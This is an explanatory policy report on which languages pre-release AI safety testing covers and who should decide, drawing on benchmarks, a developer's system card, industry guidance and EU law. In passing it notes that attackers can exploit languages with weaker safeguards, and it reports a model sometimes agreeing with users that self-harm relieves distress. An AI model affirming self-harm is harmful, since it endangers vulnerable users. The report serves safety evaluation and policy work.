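# Which languages AI safety testing must cover before release, and who decides

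## What it means to test a model's safety in a language

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Current models can reply in a great many of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, but developers check whether those replies are safe in far fewer. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a report on them. Twenty had wide multilingual support. Developers reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages for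 only five. There is no settled rule for who chooses which languages to test.

### Testing before release

In pre-deployment testing, a developer's staff and outside specialists check a model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before it is released. In some tests, they put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the bad answers. In others, known as red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave unsafely. Both methods test the model's safeguards, which include the refusals it learned in training, the classifiers (separate programs that screen messages for harmful content) and the monitoring of the model in use.

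Developers report the results in a system card, the document on safety tests that accompanies a release. Some companies, including Google, call it a model card. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes the usual process, in which in-house and external red teams probe the model and the developer summarises their findings in a public card. A frontier safety framework, by contrast, is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does at set thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as typically a set of if-then commitments, under which the developer takes a given measure if a model reaches a given level of danger. That definition doesn't mention language, so a developer could run every threshold test in English and still have a framework.

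"Safety" covers several things. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) distinguishes content safety (whether the model produces hateful, sexual or self-harm material), resistance to jailbreaks (whether someone can persuade it to do what it was trained to refuse) and the safety of agents, which are models that act through software tools and might commit fraud or leak private data. A model can test well on one of these in a given language without having been tested on the others.

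### Resource levels

Researchers usually sort languages by how much material exists to build technology with. In the most influential scheme, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted some 2,500 languages into six classes using two measures. The first was the number of labelled datasets listed in two standard catalogues. Labelled datasets are collections that people have marked up for a purpose such as translation. The second was the amount of unlabelled text, for which they used Wikipedia pages.

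| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
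| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The two lowest classes in this table together have about two billion speakers, although many of the languages in them are tiny. Amharic and Swahili, which Joshi and colleagues list with 22 million and 18 million speakers, are both in class 2 alongside Irish. Their paper opens by comparing two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and one with 18 million. The larger had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets in the catalogues, while the smaller had 5,500 articles and 2 datasets. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few datasets and few tools, however many people speak it. The long tail is the thousands of languages that each account for a very small share of AI use and data.

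*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scheme predates modern language models, and proposes four tiers based on the number of words in a large, cleaned-up crawl of the web. Languages are extremely low-resource (up to 5 million words), low-resource (up to 2 billion), mid-resource (up to 100 billion) or high-resource (more than 100 billion). By this count too, the amount of text in a language does not always match its number of speakers. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence online, while Saraiki has millions of speakers but very little text online.

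Researchers also disagree on what is scarce when they call a language low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, distinguishes four aspects of "resourcedness" behind the term. Swahili is low-resource by its share of a standard web crawl (under 0.1%), but Onuoha and colleagues class it as middling because a developer would find more safety data for Swahili than for Hausa. Both descriptions are accurate, so a rule to "test all mid-resource languages" would include or exclude Swahili depending on which one the rule's author had in mind.

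Safety testing closely tracks how well-resourced a language is. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) applied the six resource classes to 51 multilingual benchmarks. The ten languages it counted as Winners had been evaluated on a median of 14 kinds of task, while most of the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 had been evaluated on one to three, typically translation or sentiment. Safety tests were scarce for all languages, and Uppadhyay and colleagues call them "effectively nonexistent" for low-resource ones. That is a little too strong now, since several datasets for African languages appeared in 2026, but it is still close to true for most low-resource languages.

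### What counts as one language

Even the number 7,000 depends on where one draws the lines between languages and dialects, and a tester has to draw finer ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes and offices from several countries tested two models in ten languages, including Cantonese. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, around a dozen spoken dialects and no standard spelling, and people write it in either traditional or simplified Chinese characters. The Canadian team chose the Hong Kong dialect in traditional characters and judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some of the questions no longer worked as tests. One depended on T. S. Eliot's poems being under copyright, which had expired in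 Canada in 2016. A result labelled "Cantonese" in a table would therefore cover only one dialect, in one script, for one community.

People also mix languages within a sentence. In the joint exercise, the models gave mixed-language answers in every language except English and French. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers report results by dialect or script where relevant and include mixed-language prompts. A developer who did this for 20 languages would need many more than 20 sets of tests.

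### What a tested language needs

A developer that wants to say it has tested a model in a language needs prompts in that language, people or programs to give them to the model, graders to judge the answers, a pass mark, and a published result. The joint exercise had most of these, and it shows where the difficulties lie.

The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English or Japanese, by hand or by machine with native speakers checking. The prompts covered five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on the models. An automated grader (a language model that judges another model's answers) marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators in the participating institutes marked them again. Where the two disagreed, the human judgement took precedence.

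A pass mark requires two standards. The first determines whether a single answer is acceptable. The institutes set one for each category. On privacy, for instance, an answer must not endorse, enable or encourage the disclosure of private information. The second is the minimum share of acceptable answers for the model as a whole, below which the developer holds back the release or fixes the problem. The institutes did not set this minimum. They reported that the two models averaged 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable answers.

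The institutes published the results under the names Model A and Model B, so readers cannot tell which model to avoid. In Kiswahili (Swahili), the gap between the two reached 31 percentage points in some categories, which would matter to a Kenyan school choosing between them. The institutes' aim, however, was to improve testing methods, and they describe the scores as indicative only.

Results also have to be published separately for each language, because an average can hide a low score. When Yong and colleagues recalculated some older scores, Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. Onuoha and colleagues similarly argue for inspecting the "language slice", the part of a dataset that belongs to one language. A dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain, for one of those languages, only a few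 hundred machine-translated prompts that a single person checked. Language coverage therefore has to mean both the set of languages in which developers or others ran a given safety test and the depth of testing in each.

### "Tested in Swahili"

Researchers have paid more attention to Swahili than to most African languages, so there are enough examples to compare how much the depth of testing can vary. Swahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda.

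In the least thorough tests, a tester runs an English question set through translation software and has a model score the answers, without involving anyone who speaks the language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes machine-translated data as the first approach to making systems safe in these languages, and warns that problems go undiscovered where translation is weak. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares stereotypes in English and Swahili output, also used machine-translated prompts, but had native speakers review them. The reviewers found grammatical errors, muddled tenses and badly chosen words, including the wrong Swahili word for the "comfort" in "comfort zone". The study defends its results by arguing that this anglicised Swahili is closer to English than natural Swahili is, so the true difference between the languages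 is probably larger than the one it measured.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) go much further in *AfriGuard*. They had a language model invent scenarios set in particular African countries and write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each, all in English. Three native speakers from the relevant country judged whether the scenarios were plausible and labelled every prompt. Translation software then translated the prompts into Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations, producing a test set of 982 Swahili prompts. An automated grader assessed the models' refusals, and humans checked a sample. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) also combines model-written text with human expertise, using dialogues that a model wrote based on English questions from African experts.

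*Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which Google and Makerere University in Uganda recruited doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in five African countries and trained them, partly in workshops, to write questions likely to draw an unsafe answer. They wrote in sprints that typically lasted two to four weeks, and reviewers who knew the language and region checked their work. One Swahili entry from Kenya concerns the belief, which its writer attributes to some communities, that schooling is wasted on children with intellectual disabilities. A translated American question set would be unlikely to include that prompt.

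Still, the Amplify data has limited depth. It holds 8,091 questions by 155 experts in seven languages, but more than 60% are in English. Akan, the most common African language in it, makes up nearly 11%, so fewer than 900 questions are in Swahili. To test a particular model, someone also has to put the questions to it and grade its answers.

Safety tests also differ in which harms they cover. In a later joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Kenya's institute contributed a Swahili section that tested models acting as agents on tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues regard it as serious work, but note that it would be wrong to conclude from it that "Kiswahili safety has been evaluated", because it left out hate speech, self-harm and other harms.

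### Two risks, two lists

Testing a model's safety in a language addresses two different risks. The first is that people who use the model in their own language may get unsafe answers. Ugandan contributors to Amplify wrote a number of questions around false beliefs about HIV, and an answer that confirms such a belief endangers the person who asked. The second is that someone seeking dangerous help, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack, may get it by asking in a language where the safeguards are weaker. This can harm anyone, including people who have never heard of the language.

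These reasons lead to different lists of languages to test. If the worry is harm to speakers, it makes sense to start where many people use the model and can't switch to another language. Zamir and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, which is an argument for testing Chichewa. If the worry is misuse, the number of speakers matters much less. The Frontier Model Forum says adversarial testing needs a broader range of languages than ordinary testing, because an attacker can exploit any language, including one that hardly anybody uses with the model. It adds that English-only tests may underestimate what a model can do, since some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

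The same answer can count as safe on one view and unsafe on the other. Azime and colleagues found that when models mishandled unsafe prompts in African languages, it was often because the language of the reply was too poor to help anyone, not because the model had refused. Someone worried about misuse can tolerate such a reply, at least until a more fluent model is released, but it fails a speaker who needed to hear why a plan was dangerous and where to turn instead.

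The two risks also differ in how much it matters which languages a developer supports. A supported language is one in which the developer says the model is meant to be used. Models understand many others because their training data included text in those languages. One of the two models in the joint exercise officially supported only English, though it could work in other languages, and neither officially supported Cantonese. Yong and colleagues observe that red-teaming mostly focuses on the languages used in a model's later rounds of training, and they doubt that it is safe to exempt the rest. A developer can say with some justification that it never offered its product to speakers of an unsupported language, though the model still answers them. This argument does not address the risk through a language, because an attacker has no reason to use only supported languages.

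There are several ways to decide which languages a developer must test before release. Developers could choose for themselves, as Anthropic did with the seven languages in its tests. Legislators could require testing by law and specify how the languages are determined. National testing institutes could each take responsibility for the languages of their own country. Or the list could follow from the principle that developers owe every group of speakers the same protection.

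## The case for letting developers choose, and what they test now

In practice, developers already choose. In September, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model (*System Card*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic gives access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The company ran most of the tests itself, brought in outside testers for some of the others, and decided what the results meant for the release. The model's successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), followed ten weeks later.

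The four risk thresholds that Anthropic sets out in the card don't determine which languages it has to test. Each concerns what a model could do or help someone do. For example, a model reaches the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use them. Presumably help in Russian or Urdu would count as much as help in English. If so, a test in English can only show that a model has crossed the threshold. To show that it hasn't, a developer also needs some reason to think the model is no more helpful in any other language. That is often a fair assumption, because models tend to do best in English.

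### Which tests have languages attached

The test with the clearest language coverage uses single harmful requests. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 prompts from 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and counts the replies that don't help with the harm. It runs the test with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai. Businesses that build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface (the API) don't get those instructions and have to write their own. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the prompts without the instructions and 99.53% with them. Neither figure includes the effect of the separate classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds when the model is in use.

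A matching set of prompts in the same seven languages contains sensitive questions that the model should answer. The model refused none of these questions without the instructions and 0.34% with them.

For many of its other safety tests, Anthropic names no language.

| Test | Languages named | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, 16 policy areas | Seven | One pooled score for each set-up |
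| Single benign requests, same areas | Seven | One pooled score for each set-up |
| Single requests on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders | "All tested languages" | One pooled score per topic and set-up |
| Long conversations with a simulated user | None | A score per risk area |
| Election requests (300 harmful, 300 benign) | None | One score for each set |
| Political even-handedness (1,350 prompt pairs) | None | Overall scores |
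| Expert red-teaming on biological and chemical weapons | None | Experts' ratings |
| Attempts to get past the cybersecurity safeguards | None | Results per testing team |
| General knowledge (GMMLU) | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | One average |
| Knowledge of Indian contexts (MILU) | Ten Indian languages and English | One average |

"None" in this table doesn't prove that Anthropic tested only in English. A reader simply can't tell.

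This matters most in long conversations. Anthropic's policy specialists describe an imaginary user, including the user's goals and how they pursue them. An older Claude model then generates that user's messages, and a conversation counts as a success only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 succeeded 60% of the time without the claude.ai instructions, with a margin of error of 14 points, and 94% of the time with them. On single requests about the same subject, it scored 99.30% without the instructions. Anthropic ran the single-request tests, on which the model does better, in seven languages, but doesn't say which languages it used for the conversations.

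Another set of long conversations concerns covert influence campaigns. The scenarios include adapting a government's messages for new audiences, which would often involve a second language. Because a model writes the user's side of these conversations, Anthropic could have it write in Hindi or Swahili at little extra cost. But it would be expensive to find people to check that the Swahili sounds natural and that the automated grader judges the replies correctly.

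Anthropic covers far more languages when it tests what the model knows than when it tests how the model handles harmful requests. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a general knowledge test in 42 languages and 93.0% on the Indian test, which covers eleven. The harmful-request tests leave out at least 35 of the 42 languages and nine of the eleven, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so a program can mark the Yoruba answers, whereas someone has to judge whether a reply about an overdose is safe. But a model that can pass an exam in Yoruba can presumably also answer a dangerous question in Yoruba. Anthropic tells readers that "output quality varies by language", but not how safety varies.

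### What a pooled score can hide

The overall score of 94.67% could hide a much lower score in one language. Anthropic doesn't give the share of prompts in each language, but if all seven had an equal share, the overall failure rate of 5.33% means that their individual failure rates add up to 7 × 5.33, or 37.3 percentage points. Those rates might all be equal. But if six of the languages scored 97%, they would account for only 18 of those points and leave 19.3 for the seventh, which would have scored 80.7%. Speakers of that language would get a harmful reply to about one such request in five, and speakers of the other six to one in 33. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.73 points wouldn't reveal this gap, because it covers only the uncertainty in the overall rate.

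If the overall failure rate is *F* and a language supplies a share *w* of the prompts, the failure rate in that language can be anything up to *F*/*w*. This limit also shows when a pooled score is good enough. A pooled refusal rate of zero, for example, means that no prompt was refused in any language. On claude.ai the overall failure rate was 0.47%, so if the seven languages had equal shares of the prompts, none could have failed on more than 3.3% of its prompts. This suggests that a fix Anthropic made once, in the system prompt, worked in every language it tested.

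The limit becomes less useful as the list grows. With 42 equally weighted languages, the same 0.47% would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 20% in one of them. At the 5.33% rate, the model could fail on every prompt in one language and still fail on some in others. A developer that responded to criticism by adding 35 languages but still published one number would therefore tell each group of speakers less than Anthropic does now. The limit is also less useful for a language with a small share of the prompts. If only 2% of the prompts were in Hindi, the claude.ai figure would be compatible with a Hindi failure rate of 23.5%.

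These are the limits of what the published figures allow, and results in the seven languages may be close together. Anthropic could easily settle the matter by reporting results by language, because it must already know which language each prompt was in. It does discuss results by subject, explaining that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, came from prompts about illegal drugs. On those prompts, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers not to rely on a single aggregate score, and to report results by language, type of harm, the method the testers used, and how much the human graders disagreed.

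Pooling scores across languages can also change which of two models looks safer. Yong and colleagues show this with harmlessness scores for models from 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT averaged 85.6 over ten languages, against 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2. But ChatGPT's score fell from 99.0 in English to 62.6 in Bengali, where PaLM-2 scored 78.1. Someone who used the averages to choose a model for Bengali speakers would have picked the wrong one. Yong and colleagues want developers to publish the score for the worst language next to the average, which would add one column to a table of results.

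### How many developers report anything

Anthropic discloses more than most developers did a year earlier. In May 2025, Yong and colleagues counted only five leading models with reports of multilingual safety work. They picked the models from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models and vote for the better answer. They describe the efforts of Meta, Cohere and OpenAI as serious but limited in scope.

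That count measures disclosure, so a company that had tested in Hindi without mentioning it would look the same as one that hadn't tested at all. The count may also overstate how common testing is, because it leaves out developers who published no report, and they are unlikely to be the most thorough. The field also moves quickly, and Anthropic's harmful-request tests would count in its favour today.

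Even a developer that publishes which languages it tested can't control which languages the model is later used in. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, an open model that anyone can download and retrain, gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other researchers then adapted the model for Indonesian, which wasn't among the eight.

The research that developers might draw on has the same bias. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that did not concern language-model safety. Papers on English alone outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Other languages mostly appeared in groups. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages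 and so could include little about any of them. The imbalance was greatest in work on jailbreaks and on training models to behave well, the two areas of research a developer would most need when extending its safeguards.

Just over half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never mentioned that they were about English, while every paper on another language named it. This is a reason to suspect that the unnamed language in a system card is usually English too.

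Public benchmarks haven't filled the gap. AILuminate, a safety test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm in English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. That is fewer languages than Anthropic tests by itself.

### The developers' case

Developers' poor record doesn't show that anyone else would choose better. The Frontier Model Forum's brief assumes that developers will choose the languages, without arguing that they should, and the Forum, as an association of AI companies, has an interest in who decides. Still, the brief contains most of a good argument for letting developers choose.

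The first argument for letting developers choose is that they have better information. The Forum wants developers to choose languages according to risk, considering the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, how low-resource a language is, what hostile groups are doing in a region, and how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage. Anyone can look up the number of speakers, but it is much harder to find out what hostile groups are doing with a particular model, and the company running it is best placed to see. Anthropic based its election prompts on patterns in real use, and it sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models to check how often its safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work. If people in one region began probing the model in Pashto, Anthropic could notice it in its own traffic, whereas a legislator would probably learn of it only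 if Anthropic reported it.

What a test should measure also depends on the threat. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Forum says, it should measure uplift, which is how much further someone can get with the model than without it. Uplift depends partly on the language. Anthropic's experts rate it from 0 to 4, where 0 means that the model offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A web search in English turns up far more than one in Lao, so the same reply could deserve a 0 for someone who reads English and a higher score for someone who reads only Lao, though translation software narrows this difference. Uplift also depends on the country. The Forum points out that a reply that looks low-risk elsewhere might really help an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. No one can measure all this for thousands of languages, and a fixed list based on the number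 of speakers would misdirect much of the effort.

Sometimes a threat analysis shows that a test isn't needed. Anthropic already treats its recent models as though they had crossed the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and protects them accordingly, so finding that Fable 5.1 is also dangerous in Korean would change nothing about that threshold. It does matter whether the protections, including the classifiers, work in Korean. The Forum says nobody yet knows how much of the weakness outside English comes from the models and how much from the classifiers around them, and it recommends testing the two separately. A rule that only required "biological weapons testing in 20 languages" could lead a company to spend its money on the capability test and neglect the classifiers.

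Since full testing in 7,000 languages is impossible, the Forum proposes three tiers of depth. High-priority languages would get the full range of tests, additional languages would get a basic version, and low-resource languages would get a minimum "safety floor" along with research funding. Adversarial testing would cover more languages than the tiers suggest. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and it fits the two kinds of risk. It concentrates thorough testing where there are many people to protect, while still searching widely for weak points that an attacker could use.

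However, the Forum doesn't assign languages to the tiers, give weights for its criteria or define the safety floor. Two companies could follow the brief and still classify Swahili differently, one putting it in the top tier because it has many speakers and the other in the bottom tier because it is low-resource. A supporter of developer choice would say that they should classify it differently if one has many users in East Africa and the other has none.

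Secrecy is another reason to keep the work inside companies. A good test question about biological weapons can contain information that would help someone make one, and each translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles the question adds to the risk of a leak. American export controls may also apply, and a company could then need legal clearance before showing the question to a biologist in another country. Public questions also end up in training data. A model may then do well because it was trained on the answers, which is harder to detect when it was trained on a translation of them. The Forum therefore favours private test sets that developers replace regularly.

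This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold which languages a developer used or how the model scored in each. The Forum itself calls for shared standards for disclosing methods and aggregate results. Publishing scores by language might show attackers which languages to try first. For weapons and cyberattacks, a developer could share the scores only with governments and vetted researchers, since the Forum already envisages different levels of access. The concern about attackers hardly applies to scores for how a model handles self-harm in Hindi, and the people who most need those scores are Hindi speakers and those who build products for them.

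Qualified experts are also scarce. Testing a model on chemical weapons in Korean requires chemists who speak Korean natively and whom the company can trust with dangerous material. Expert ratings are already uncertain without the language requirement. Two of the chemists on Anthropic's panel found its model about as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. One Korean-speaking chemist's rating would therefore be weak evidence of whether the model is more dangerous in Korean, so each language would need several experts. Testing also takes time. One outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Repeating that in Anthropic's seven languages would take that team over 500 hours per release.

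Finally, developers have access that outsiders lack, and they can act on what they find. Anthropic did much of its biological testing on a version of the model without trained refusals, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. Outside testers can use such a version only if the company provides it. Before launch, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes agreed with users that self-harm relieves distress. The company changed the claude.ai instructions to discourage this, which partly fixed it. An outside body that had to approve the list of languages for each version would need to work very fast, with ten weeks between one version and the next.

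### Who bears the harm

A developer that skips testing in a language saves money, and most of any resulting harm falls on other people. Someone who gets bad medical advice in Chichewa may never complain to the company in California, which would then have little reason to look for the problem.

Developers can reply that if someone used their model in a serious attack, they would face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, whatever language the attacker wrote in. This argument is convincing for rare disasters that make the news, but much less so for small harms spread over many people, which are the kind that unsafe answers to ordinary users usually cause.

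Developers' disclosures suggest that they test for everyday harms in more languages than they do for weapons and cyberattacks, the opposite of what one would expect if incentives explained everything. Anthropic names seven languages for its general harmful-request tests and none for its expert red-teaming on biological weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum finds tests for weapons and advanced cyberattacks "especially concentrated in English". The shortage of experts and the need for secrecy probably explain more of this than indifference does. That explanation reflects better on the developers, but it does less to support letting them choose, because even a company with every reason to test in other languages may fail to do so. The companies have at least acknowledged the gap, most recently in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026.

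A developer that chooses its own tests also decides what the results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the later model's system card doesn't make clear what score would have put the model over Anthropic's next biological weapons threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many such cards, thinks the company's judgement leads to good decisions most of the time, and he agrees with this one. But he disputes its conclusion that the model falls short of a threshold for automated AI research. If outsiders can't tell what counts as a failing score on the existing tests, a Hindi score won't help them much until the company also says what it would do about a bad one.

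### People missing from the data

The other objection is that the usage data that is supposed to help developers choose well undercounts speakers of languages their models handle badly. If a model writes poor Chichewa, some speakers will give up on it, and others will switch to English if they can and be counted as English users. Chichewa will then look unimportant, so the developer will put little work into it and the model's Chichewa will stay poor.

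Suppose two languages have 20 million speakers each. The model is fluent in the first, where it has two million users, and clumsy in the second, where it has 100,000. A developer that ranks languages by traffic will put the first ahead by 20 to 1. But if the model answers risky questions badly 1% of the time in the first language and 20% of the time in the second, and every user asks one such question, it will give 20,000 bad answers in each. The traffic figures also leave out the 19.9 million speakers of the second language who don't use the model, some of whom would if it were better in their language.

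Information about threats can mislead in the same way. A developer learns about misuse partly through classifiers and monitoring. If these work badly in a language, they will catch fewer attacks in it, and the language will look safe. A developer that relied on its own records might therefore leave out of its testing the languages in which its model is easiest to misuse.

The Forum can answer part of this. Its first criterion is the number of speakers, which doesn't depend on how well a model serves them, and it counts low-resource status as a risk factor in itself. It also insists on wider adversarial testing, which includes looking for attacks where the records show none. But its criteria for the top tier include "resource availability", which favours languages that already have data and experts, and the brief places low-resource languages in the bottom tier from the start. A language can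 therefore rank high for risk and still get the least testing, because it lacks the materials testing requires. The Forum asks developers to document such trade-offs clearly, but it doesn't propose letting anyone outside the company, including the people who speak the language, overrule the developer.

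## The case for a legal duty, and what the EU AI Act and other laws require

A law could set the languages for safety testing, or at least limit developers' choice, but none of the main AI laws in Europe, the United States or China does so yet. The European Union requires safety tests of the most powerful models but doesn't specify which languages to test in. California requires developers to publish the languages a model supports but doesn't require them to test in those languages.

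The first argument for a legal duty is that if every company has to run the same tests, none falls behind by running them. Without that duty, a company that spends three extra weeks testing in Bengali and Swahili releases its model three weeks after a rival that skips those tests, and few customers will notice the difference.

A common rule would also make results comparable. At present each developer picks its own languages and prompts, so a school in Riga can't find out which of two models handles self-harm better in Latvian. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, includes a finding that not all developers were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". A regulator can also fine a company that ignores a legal duty, whereas a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

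### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It treats general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, separately from "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications or marking exams. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

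| Part of the AI Act | What it covers | Language | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Absent, arguably implied | 2 August 2025 (enforceable from 2 August 2026) |
| Annex XI | Documentation of a model's data and tests | Absent | 2 August 2025 (enforceable from 2 August 2026) |
| Article 92 | The AI Office's own evaluations of models | Absent, but the Office could choose any | 2 August 2026 |
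| Article 10 | Data for high-risk systems | Implied | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Instructions for high-risk systems | Implied | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons clearly qualify, but bad advice to one person in Maltese doesn't unless it is part of a much larger problem.

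Annex XI lists what the developer must document. For models with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, the results, and any red-teaming. The developer must also describe the model's input and output formats, such as text or images, but the annex doesn't mention languages. So a developer could describe its red-teaming at length without saying that every prompt was in English, although a regulator could ask.

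The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model. It can test in any language, whether an official EU language such as Latvian or another such as Tibetan. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

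The 2026 amendments also extended the AI Office's oversight to products. According to Cooley, the Office is now solely responsible for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors such as policing and banking. This matters for language testing because some safeguards, such as the instructions Anthropic's model gets on claude.ai, are part of the product, and a regulator that looked only at the model would miss them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, adds that the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

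The rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring tests in particular languages. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to reflect, as far as the system's purpose requires, the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use it. A company that sells Estonian employers a tool for ranking job applications would have trouble arguing that English test data met this standard. Article 13 requires instructions that, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for, which could include speakers of a particular language. The Act's preamble calls for instructions in a language that the businesses using the system can easily understand, but a company could translate the instructions into Estonian without having tested the system in Estonian.

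These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. The European Union said it delayed them partly because technical standards weren't ready. Those standards are the most natural place where the EU could specify which languages a test must cover, so any decision made there is delayed too. Even once the high-risk rules apply, they won't cover a general chatbot that someone asks about an overdose.

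### Where the Code of Practice mentions language

Article 55 is short, and the details are in a code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers don't have to sign the code, but those who do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, the safety chapter, one of three, matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

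The words "language" and "linguistic" do not appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, although its 40 pages are otherwise detailed. The chapter specifies how long a typical evaluation should take (at least 20 business days), how strong the encryption of a model's parameters should be, and what qualifies someone to run the tests. The listed qualifications include a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field, but not knowledge of the language of the prompts.

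The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes with a *Model Documentation Form* for recording facts about a model. Apart from the phrase "natural language tasks" in a list of possible uses, the form mentions language only once, in the entry on data. There the developer describes the main characteristics of its training, testing and validation data, "where applicable". Language is one of the examples, along with subject area, geography and type of media, and the recommended length for the whole answer is 200 words.

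The form's entry on testing data is the closest it comes to covering which languages were tested. If a set of harmful prompts counts as testing data, a developer should arguably say which languages the prompts were in. But "testing data" might mean only the examples that engineers hold back during training to check that the model is learning. The form has no entry for the languages a model supports or for its results in each language.

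The answer isn't public either. The AI Office and national authorities can see it only if the Office asks for it and needs it for its work, and they must keep it confidential. Businesses that build on the model don't receive it at all. The form entitles a company in Vilnius that wants to offer a Lithuanian chatbot to know the maximum length of text the model accepts, but not whether anyone tested the model in Lithuanian.

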